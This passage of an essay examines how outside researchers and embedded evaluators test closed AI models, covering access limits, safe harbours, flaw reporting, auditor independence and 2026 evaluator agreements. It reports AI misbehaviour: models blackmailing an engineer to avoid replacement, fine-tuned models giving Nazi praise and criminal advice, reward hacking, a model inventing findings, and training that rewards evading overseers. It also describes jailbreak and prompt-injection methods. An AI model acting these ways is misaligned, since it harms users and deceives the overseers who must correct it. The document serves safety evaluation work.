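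Disclosure rules tend to miss the ties that matter most for closed models. Most scientists know to declare payments and shares, but *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) found that they vary in whether they declare past funding or special access to data. Policy papers have the same problem. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises a prominent paper on AI regulation for not disclosing the industry ties of five of its 17 authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research.

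### What drug research has measured

Medicine has much better evidence than AI research does on how sponsorship affects results. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that reports of clinical trials usually name their funders and that many trials are similar enough to compare. AI papers don't usually name their funders, and few AI studies are similar enough to compare.

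*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by source of funding. It found that studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked. If 50 in every 100 other studies were favourable, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would be. The estimate for harms, which would be more relevant to AI safety, was too uncertain to show a difference in either direction.

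The review also found that conclusions were 0.83 times as likely to agree with the results in sponsored studies as in other studies. If the two matched in 90 of every 100 other studies, they would match in about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones. Standard checks of a study's methods did not explain the bias, so a reader could examine a sponsored study carefully and find nothing wrong. TranspariMED (2017), which campaigns for openness in medical research, notes that the review's explanations for the bias include the choice of questions and the selective reporting of good results.

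This effect probably has the same direction in AI, but the number does not carry over. A drug stays the same after the trial, but a provider that gets a bad result can retrain the model and test it again. The second result may be favourable because the model has improved, or because the new training happened to suit the test.

Industry-funded studies also sometimes report less favorable results than independent ones. In animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, researchers without industry funding found effects nearly three times as large as those in industry-funded work, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. Only three of the 49 studies had purely industry funding, so the comparison is uncertain. But a company has good reason to test a drug strictly before it pays for trials in people.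 By the same logic, an AI provider may be more honest in its private tests before a launch than in the tests it publishes.

### Does publishing a fault get it fixed?

Research on software flaws is the closest precedent for what happens after an outsider publishes a fault. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora and colleagues (2010) found that once a security flaw became public, a software company that had not yet fixed it was almost two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. For example, a steady 4% chance of repair each week would rise to about 10%, and the average wait would fall from 25 weeks to 10.

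Publication also costs the company money. *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (Telang and Wattal, 2007) found that a software company lost about 0.6% of its market value on average when someone announced a flaw in its product. Small companies, companies with strong competitors, and companies with no fix ready lost more. For a company worth $100 billion, 0.6% is $600 million. Companies therefore have strong reasons to fix flaws before they become public and to hope that nobody publishes them.

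These results should apply fairly well to a published method for getting past a model's safeguards, which resembles a security flaw, but they apply less well to a subtle safety problem. Engineers can usually agree on whether a security flaw is fixed, but a provider could dispute the size of a dialect gap for months, and closing it might make the model worse at something else. Investors may also ignore a small difference in refusals, in which case publication would put little pressure on the provider.

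AI researchers have ways to publish what they find. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that nine allow public disclosure. But most recipients don't automatically pass reports on, so a researcher who finds the same fault in models from several providers has to report it to each one. Several of the systems also accept only security vulnerabilities.

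### When bad news is good publicity

Providers sometimes publish alarming findings about their own models, and sceptics suspect them of advertising. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Critics called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay had done the company little harm and had publicised the model as remarkable.

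In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the model doing most of the work. Some security researchers complained that the report lacked the technical evidence they needed to check it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Meta published open models, so he too had an interest in the debate over regulation. Anthropic also acknowledged in the report that Claude had exaggerated its findings and invented some of them, which a company would be unlikely to include in an advertisement.

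A company can be sincere about a danger and still benefit from publicising it, so arguing about motives rarely settles anything. It is more useful to ask which dangers make a product sound impressive. If publicity matters, providers should be more willing to publish evidence that a model can break into computers, which makes it sound powerful, than evidence that it fails tenants who speak a dialect, which makes it sound badly made. The interviews about bias suggest that they are, but nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of finding directly.

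Conference papers don't report many alarming results. Silva counted only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, on biological risk, dangerous capabilities, scheming and the control of models that might resist their developers. But companies often publish such findings in system cards and blog posts, which the study did not cover.

### The penalty for candour

Publishing test results can also make an honest company look worse than its rivals. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card that described a test set in a fictional company. The model read emails saying that a new system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In 84% of runs it tried to blackmail him. News coverage treated this mainly as a story about Claude.

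The following month Anthropic published results for a similar test on 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The behaviour was common across the industry, but Anthropic had been the first to report it and had received most of the bad publicity. It did not obviously lose customers as a result. The company said its annualised revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August, although nobody knows what it would have earned without the bad publicity.

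The later protest over Claude Fable 5 had greater consequences for Anthropic, because the company had to change its product. Candour also carries legal risk, since California's complaint against OpenAI cites research that the company chose to publish.

A simple count of faults rewards companies that test less. Suppose one provider runs 1,000 tests and finds a fault in 2% of them, while another runs 100 and finds a fault in 5%. The first reports 20 faults and the second reports five, although the second provider's model fails more than twice as often. OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control means little without the number of tests and comparable figures from other providers.

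Defenders of voluntary disclosure reply that business customers reward openness, and the three highest scorers in the Transparency Index do sell mainly to businesses. But Wan and colleagues think the large differences between companies mostly reflect how much each one cares about transparency, rather than market pressure. The business customers Reuel's interviewee described were asking mainly about toxic output, so a provider that volunteered its dialect results would be giving buyers information that few had asked for. A housing association can change that for its own contract by giving every bidder the same dialect test.

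## What outside researchers are able and allowed to test

A university researcher who wants to run the same dialect test has no contract to offer the provider, but she can open an account, pay for a few thousand requests and count the refusals. The provider's rules probably allow that, but they probably don't allow her to test whether a user's prompts can bypass the model's safeguards. Even with full permission, she couldn't learn from the model's answers alone why it treats the dialect differently.

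### What the terms of service forbid

OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". Anthropic's 2025 usage policy bans jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around the model's safety training, unless Anthropic has authorised the work. Companies need such rules because criminals use these techniques, but researchers have to try to get past a safeguard to find out whether it works.

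*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven AI companies. Several promised not to sue people who reported traditional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. Most of these promises did not cover researchers who got a model to produce hate speech or false information. Anthropic and Meta also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, warned users that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You" if they knowingly infringed copyright and it cost the company money.

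A researcher is much more likely to lose her account than to end up in court. Longpre and colleagues know of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. In one case, the artist Reid Southen repeatedly lost his Midjourney account while showing that its model plagiarised images, and the lost subscriptions cost him hundreds of dollars. A suspension would especially damage research on subtle problems, such as whether a model becomes more flattering from month to month, because the researcher can't go back and collect data for the months she missed.

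Nobody knows how common suspensions are. The evidence comes from informal conversations among people who do this research, so it leaves out anyone the rules scared off. The same people say that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. They also describe colleagues choosing milder tests to stay out of trouble, such as studying text when images would have been more revealing.

Researchers who break a company's rules could be sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law that lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it authorised. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed this law, holding that people who are entitled to see information don't break it merely by using that information for a forbidden purpose. A researcher with an ordinary account therefore has a good defence, but it is less clear how the law treats deliberate attacks on a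 model. In 2024, when OpenAI asked a court to dismiss parts of the New York Times's copyright suit, it accused the newspaper of hacking ChatGPT to produce its evidence.

The second law, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. In 2023 a petitioner requested an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress, who decides such requests on the Copyright Office's advice, refused in October 2024. The Office had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from AI companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. If that is right, researchers would gain more from a promise by the companies than from a change in copyright law.

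### The safe harbour proposals

Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which a company would promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its published rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat the research as authorised under the computer-fraud law, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any of its terms that forbid the work. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

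The second promise, a technical safe harbour, would protect researchers' accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers and would not restrict a study because its results might hurt the business. It would also have independent reviewers judge research proposals, explain how to appeal against a suspension, and restore the accounts of researchers it had wrongly penalised.

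In return, researchers would test only the systems the rules cover and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and would not disrupt the service or invade anyone's privacy. A researcher who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it and delete her copies.

Criminals could claim to be researchers, but this isn't much of a problem for the legal promise, because a court can review what the person did, and someone who stole data or sold a jailbreak would have broken the rules. This is also why Longpre and colleagues insist that the company must not be the only judge of good faith. The technical promise is harder to keep, because a provider that sees someone asking about nerve agents has to decide within minutes whether to cut off their access. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or a public research programme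 could vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse of their accounts. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social-media data. But a provider could still choose only the universities it liked.

Neither promise would protect researchers from criminal law. Asking an image generator for child abuse material can be a crime whatever the motive, and only governments can make an exception.

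### What has changed since 2024

OpenAI read a draft of the proposal and extended its own safe harbour to academic research on model safety, although the exact limits remained unclear. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted security researchers versions of its models that refuse fewer requests. Hurel and colleagues point out that the programme covers only cybersecurity, so it would not help a researcher studying flattery or dialects.

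The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the broadest commitment. Companies that sign it agree to give independent external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to versions without safeguards where appropriate. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. This comes close to both safe harbours, but the Code is voluntary and Meta declined to sign it. The commitments also concern large-scale dangers from the most powerful models, and a dialect gap would rarely count as one. The Code also doesn't settle how much access is "sufficient".

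### Where to send a flaw

Researchers who find a flaw also need a way to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies with substantial AI products. About 64% had some channel for reporting flaws, but only 18% mentioned flaws specific to AI.

Those policies accept some kinds of flaws much more often than others. Model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, was in scope 90% of the time. Prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads, was in scope 71% of the time. The figures were 45% for harmful output, 27% for jailbreaks and 17% for invented facts. Companies are therefore most willing to hear about flaws that resemble ordinary security bugs. But when Piao and colleagues examined 320 real incidents involving these companies, most concerned harmful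 or misleading content.

Some of these exclusions are reasonable, because a company can fix a security hole and pay a fixed reward for it but can't pay for every false statement a model makes. A report that is out of scope may still be welcome elsewhere. Google, for example, sends complaints about content to a separate channel. The researcher who found a dialect gap would probably have to guess which channel to use.

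In 2025 Longpre and a larger group of researchers proposed a more orderly system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, with standard flaw reports, reward programmes that cover more than security, and a centre that passes each report to every company affected. In 2026 Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, which does part of that centre's job, alongside their survey of reporting systems.

Someone reporting a flaw first answers a few questions about whether it has already caused harm and whether anyone is exploiting it, and later questions depend on those answers. The form has up to 30 fields, of which only six are required. An existing form from the security organisation MITRE has 53. The person can download the report or send it to several developers and incident databases at once. They can also stay anonymous, which only three of the 12 existing systems allowed.

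FLARE-AI accepts reports of every kind of flaw, so it would accept one about dialects. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop it. Developers explained that to investigate a flaw they need to know the exact model and version, how the reporter accessed it, and the reporter's location, since local laws differ. FLARE-AI doesn't oblige companies to fix anything, and it is too new for anyone to know whether reports sent through it lead to more fixes.

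### What each kind of access can establish

Even with full permission, a researcher who has only black-box access can prove that a fault exists by producing an example, but it is much harder to prove that one doesn't. If she asks 3,000 questions and gets no harmful answer, she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000, but only for questions like hers. A service that handles ten million such questions a day could still give as many as 10,000 harmful answers a day.

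She also can't tell which part of the system produced a response. If a question about damp is refused, the model may have declined it, or a filter may have blocked it before it reached the model. The provider would need to retrain the model in the first case and adjust the filter in the second. She can't rely on the model's own explanation either. Casper and colleagues note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that the reasons a model gives often don't match how it reached its answer. They add that a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

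Still, black-box testing has advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it should be the minimum for any audit, because it examines the actual system and works the same way on every model. Testers can also repeat their questions as often as they like, which they could not do with a human decision-maker. Someone who studied only the weights would miss the filters and hidden instructions that also affect what tenants see. Google went further in 2021, telling the EU that there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. A tester with deeper access can usually run black-box tests too, and so keep their advantages.

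Grey-box access can make small differences easier to measure. If the provider revealed the probability of each word the model might write next, the researcher could ask one question about damp once in each form and read off the chance that the answer starts as a refusal, say 3% for one form and 5% for the other. Without those probabilities, she would have to ask it over a thousand times in each form. She would still need many different questions, because the gap could be large for damp and absent for broken boilers.

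White-box access lets her look for causes. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor could train a simple program to guess from the model's internal activity whether the user is liberal or conservative. If the program can't tell, the model is probably not using that information. (The program might also just be too weak.)

This works less well for dialects. A model almost certainly represents the dialect internally because it has to process the words, so finding that signal doesn't show that the model treats the speaker worse. The researcher would have to suppress the signal and see whether the extra refusals disappear.

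A researcher who has a model's weights can use its gradients to search for inputs that make it fail, which is far quicker than guessing. Researchers without the weights can partly use this method by developing an attack on an open model and then trying it on a closed one. Some of the most effective early attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way. Such an attack can prove that a closed model has a weakness, but its failure is little evidence that the model is safe, because the closed model may simply differ from the open one.

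Some questions can't be answered from a model's weights. To find out why a model performs worse in a particular dialect, a researcher would want to know who rated its answers during training and whether any of those raters spoke the dialect. She would also want the provider's own test results, so that she could avoid repeating the same tests and missing the same problems.

### The insecure-code experiment

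A surprising recent finding about closed models came from outsiders with slightly more than black-box access. OpenAI sells a fine-tuning service that trains a private copy of a model a little further on examples the customer uploads. The customer can then question the copy but never sees its weights.

In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and no warning about it. When they then asked the model about matters unrelated to programming, it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. On eight selected open-ended questions, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

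The team called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had produced bad behaviour in general. Copies trained on secure code did not show it, and in the original tests, copies trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching did not either. This suggested that the model was reacting to what the code implied about whoever would write it, rather than to the code itself.

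Any customer could use the service, so others could check the result. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found more misalignment on all six of its tests. The largest increase was 23.1 percentage points, on deception. It also cites earlier work that found little or no effect in some smaller open models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared training on insecure code with training on secure code in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large open models, and alignment fell in all four after training on insecure code.

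#### What OpenAI could see

Betley's team had shown the effect, but not what happened inside the model. OpenAI had the weights, and its researchers followed up within months. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result, then produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. One copy of GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

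To find the cause, they used a tool that splits a model's internal activity into about 2.1 million separate features, each of which responds to some kind of text. They worked in four steps:

1. They compared the features before and after the bad training and picked out 1,000 that had become more active.
2. They turned up each of these in the original GPT-4o to see whether it started to misbehave.
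3. They kept the ten with the strongest effect and checked that turning them down made the badly trained copies behave better.
4. They looked at which texts activated each of the ten.

The strongest feature responded mainly to the speech of morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". They propose that the original model had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its training text. Because insecure code is something a villain would write, training on it makes the model act more like a villain in other contexts too.

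These internal measurements detected changes that the standard tests had missed. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona was clearly more active, but the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. When the bad examples were insecure code, misbehaviour appeared on that test only when they made up 75% of the training examples. Another model, which had learned to cheat on programming tasks, also scored 0% although its toxic persona was more active than normal. Other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

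Wang and colleagues admit that their case was easy because they already knew which misbehaviour to look for. Nobody has shown that the method would find an unknown fault in a model that has been through months of ordinary training.

Outsiders can't repeat this analysis on GPT-4o, but they can look for the same mechanism in open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models and found similar features linked to jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation. By turning up single features, they made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of cases. They then searched a million web documents for text associated with those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. These results make OpenAI's explanation more credible, but they don't verify the company's measurements.

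#### The right question

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had reported that the damage was easy to repair. After 35 short training steps on secure code, the misaligned model scored only 0.1% on their main test of misalignment. Outside researchers later found a result that complicates this account.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, used the same fine-tuning service to test repairs of this kind. They trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a question contained a cue from the bad training, such as an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python code. OpenAI's quick repair may therefore have hidden part of the fault. (The two teams used different repair data, so this isn't certain.)

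Mixing good and bad examples had a similar effect. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions and 22.3% with the Python instruction. GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version of the original experiment, which had looked safe, also misbehaved when the question mentioned an educational purpose.

The clearest example comes from Dubiński and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish, 20% of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user said he was bored on a fishing trip, but never when he said he was bored on a road trip.

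A researcher who happened to mention fishing would probably need only a few dozen answers to catch this fault, while one who asked about road trips could collect a million answers and never see it. Looking inside the model could also reveal the fault, but it may be easier to notice the recipes in the training data and ask about fish. Outside researchers studying a commercial model can't see its internals or its training data.

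All these teams created the fault on purpose, so their experiments don't show that the public version of GPT-4o had it. But they show that good behavior on standard questions is weak evidence of how a model behaves in contexts that resemble a bad part of its training data.

### The security objection

Providers have a good reason to limit deeper access. Once someone copies a model's weights, the provider can't get them back, and anyone with the copy can remove the safeguards with further training. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

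Hurel and colleagues rated the security risks of each kind of access as low, medium or high, based on published research, known incidents and expert opinion. They call the ratings indicative. Google supported the project and staff from AI companies took part in the workshops, which might incline the researchers to take providers' worries seriously, but they also argue strongly for outside access. The table shows the main results alongside what a researcher gains from each kind of access.

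| Access | What a researcher gains | Risks rated high | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Proof that a fault exists, and a rough rate | Jailbreaks | Agreed rules for disclosing a jailbreak, limited testing periods |
| Changing the weights, including by fine-tuning | Behaviour that a little training brings out | Tampering, jailbreaks, harmful use, access that outlasts the project | Isolated copies, access that expires automatically |
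| Reading the weights | Evidence about internal causes | Theft, accidental leaks | Secure systems that don't allow copying |
| Training data | Evidence about where a fault came from | Rivals copying the training method, accidental leaks | Access only to what the test needs |
| Internal test results | What the provider already knows | Accidental leaks | Secure handling, a duty to report leaks |

Hurel and colleagues regard the ability to change a model's weights as the most dangerous kind of access, partly because it allows tampering, but their list of safeguards has no entry for tampering. Isolated copies, which they recommend as protection against jailbreaks, would also address much of the tampering risk.

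The ratings also don't measure how much risk a researcher adds to what the provider already accepts from its customers. OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large numbers of queries to copy the abilities of OpenAI's models, which would not have required a research programme. Paying customers can also fine-tune a private copy of a model on bad examples, and Wang and colleagues warn that someone could do so maliciously. Betley's team used the same fine-tuning service and changed only their own copy. Security is therefore a weak reason to deny researchers access that is already on sale.

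The objection is much stronger for weights and training data, which no customer gets. Safeguards matter most here, and the LLaMA leak suggests that the first should be not letting researchers take a copy home. Casper and colleagues describe two alternatives. Auditors can work at the company's offices on machines the company controls, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. Or they can work remotely through an interface that runs their analysis on the real model and returns only the results.

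Remote access needs careful design because some results reveal more about a model than they seem to. Researchers have extracted part of a commercial language model through its ordinary interface. Some combinations of internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so the provider must be able to refuse some requests, and a neutral party should settle any disputes over those refusals.

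Auditors can also leak what they learn, but so can employees. American prosecutors have charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may pose a greater risk than auditors of leaking know-how, since rival companies regularly hire each other's staff. Financial auditors handle similar secrets under confidentiality agreements, professional standards and the threat of legal penalties, but AI auditing so far has only the confidentiality agreements.

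On-site work is expensive and suits a few evaluators under contract better than the many researchers who might each have one good question. The provider could run those researchers' tests for them. The researcher with the dialect question could send in 1,500 pairs of questions, and the provider could run them on one snapshot twice, once with its filters on and once with them off. It would return the number of refusals in each dialect under each condition. If the gap between dialects disappeared with the filters off, the filters would be the likely cause. The researcher would never see the weights, the training data or any customer messages, but she would have to trust the provider to run the test as she had asked.

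## When an outside evaluator counts as independent

An evaluator working inside the company could watch the provider run the researcher's test. Readers would then have to trust the evaluator, and would want to know whether it could risk annoying the provider. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let in outside evaluators and called them independent. "Independent" can mean several things, most of which a reader can check against the published terms.

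### Six questions about any evaluator

- Who chose the evaluator, and who approves the people it sends?
- Who pays it, and does it do other business with the provider?
- Who sets the questions?
- Who decides what it can see?
- Who can stop its report, or cut parts of it?
- Who can end the arrangement?

The choice of evaluator matters even if every candidate is honest. Suppose ten organisations could assess the dialect gap. Five think two extra refusals in every hundred are serious when people need repairs, and the other five think the difference is too small to worry about. A provider that picks an evaluator whose past reports it liked will probably get one of the second five, which will sincerely report that the gap is trivial.

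Much the same is true of the questions an evaluator tests. An evaluator that agrees to test whether a model will help someone make a nerve agent can do excellent work and publish all of it without ever testing how the model answers a question about damp.

Good answers to five of the six questions don't make up for a bad answer to the remaining one. If an evaluator has its own money and sets its own research questions but the provider can block publication, the public may see only the reports the provider likes.

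### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that these details change what auditors report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting plants to have outside auditors measure their emissions and report the results to the regulator. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client.

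Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years to try a different system on 473 plants. They picked about half the plants at random and changed the rules for them in four ways:

1. Each plant got an auditor by random assignment.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Other technicians went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
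4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants began to pollute less.

Some auditors worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. But because the researchers introduced several changes together, the experiment can't separate the effect of no longer letting plants choose and pay their auditors from the effect of the auditors' fear of a repeat measurement.

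AI evaluation differs from this in two important ways. A technician can return to a chimney and compare its emissions with a legal limit, but there is no agreed measure of how likely a model is to deceive its developer. A non-profit with several donors also depends less on any one company than a small audit firm depends on its clients. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, as the plants did, so some of the same pressure probably applies.

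### METR at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. The first test of that promise came on 15 October, when Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

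Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can insist on removing a few narrow kinds of information, and METR can object publicly to a removal without revealing what was removed. These terms are much better than what the companies first wanted. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

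Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs also points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company, and that just keeping up with the documents would take most of their time.

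The ban on customer data makes sense for privacy, but it limits which faults METR can find. The best evidence of a dialect gap would be real tenants' questions and the model's refusals, but METR's staff can't read those. They could still test the model with prepared questions, or ask Anthropic for totals that don't identify anyone.

#### The lower tiers

Anthropic plans three levels of access, and METR is the only evaluator at the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of cuts as METR's publications. Anthropic says new partners start at a lower level while they show they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills.

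SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, which describes the dangers the company sees in its models. Anthropic chose the subject and can block the result, so this is closer to a private consultation than an independent audit. The company says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review.

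An evaluator may also have other business with the company it evaluates. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and Anthropic is paying for the work directly. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should be an embedded evaluator at a company they do other significant business with.

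Anthropic lists financial independence among its requirements for evaluators, so paying Accenture is hard to reconcile with its standards. The company responds that public money or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work. A fund would copy one part of the Gujarat reform. Even with a fund, Accenture's other business with Anthropic would give it a reason to evaluate the company leniently.

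### Four evaluators at OpenAI

In September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Two months later OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes these agreements in detail.

Apollo Research will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo argues that testing only the final version of a model misses problems that arise during training and internal use. Training can reward a model for evading its overseers, and later training may hide this behavior without removing it. A company's staff may also run a model on sensitive systems long before customers can use it. The attack on Hugging Face supports this argument, since OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage and a pre-release test would therefore never have taken place.

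Apollo will therefore examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The last claim supports the others, because a clean record in tests and internal use would be much less reassuring if a model could plan an attempt without leaving visible signs.

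OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The rule for conversations is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored an alert, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. When OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

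METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. METR can decide what to prioritise in that run, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire, the fourth organisation alongside Apollo, METR and Transluce, studies the internal workings of models. It will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values being a separate company, but it is awkward for Goodfire to assess a possible buyer independently.

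#### Transluce's terms

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published the fullest account of its conditions. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task properly). They will have access to a handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, and many transcripts from training.

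Transluce accepts no fee, but OpenAI pays for the computing and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and may screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but the final report will list the requests, the answers and how both affected the conclusions.

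OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will see at least one internal-only model, but the agreement also bars it from publishing results about such models, so the public would learn nothing from this pilot about a model like the one behind the July attack. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to the committee.

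A committee with the full report can ask harder questions than a reader with an edited version. But the committee belongs to the organisation being assessed, and outsiders cannot tell whether it acted on the findings.

#### The arrangements side by side

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Terms that affect independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff, close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto; narrow cuts that METR can dispute in public |
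| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Limited | Needs approval to publish |
| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Models and their safeguards | Limited so far | Anthropic pays; the companies share other business |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months, with unreleased models and training records | OpenAI can request confidentiality cuts; staff remarks need confirmation |
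| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests | No fee; nothing published on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

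### Complaints and replies

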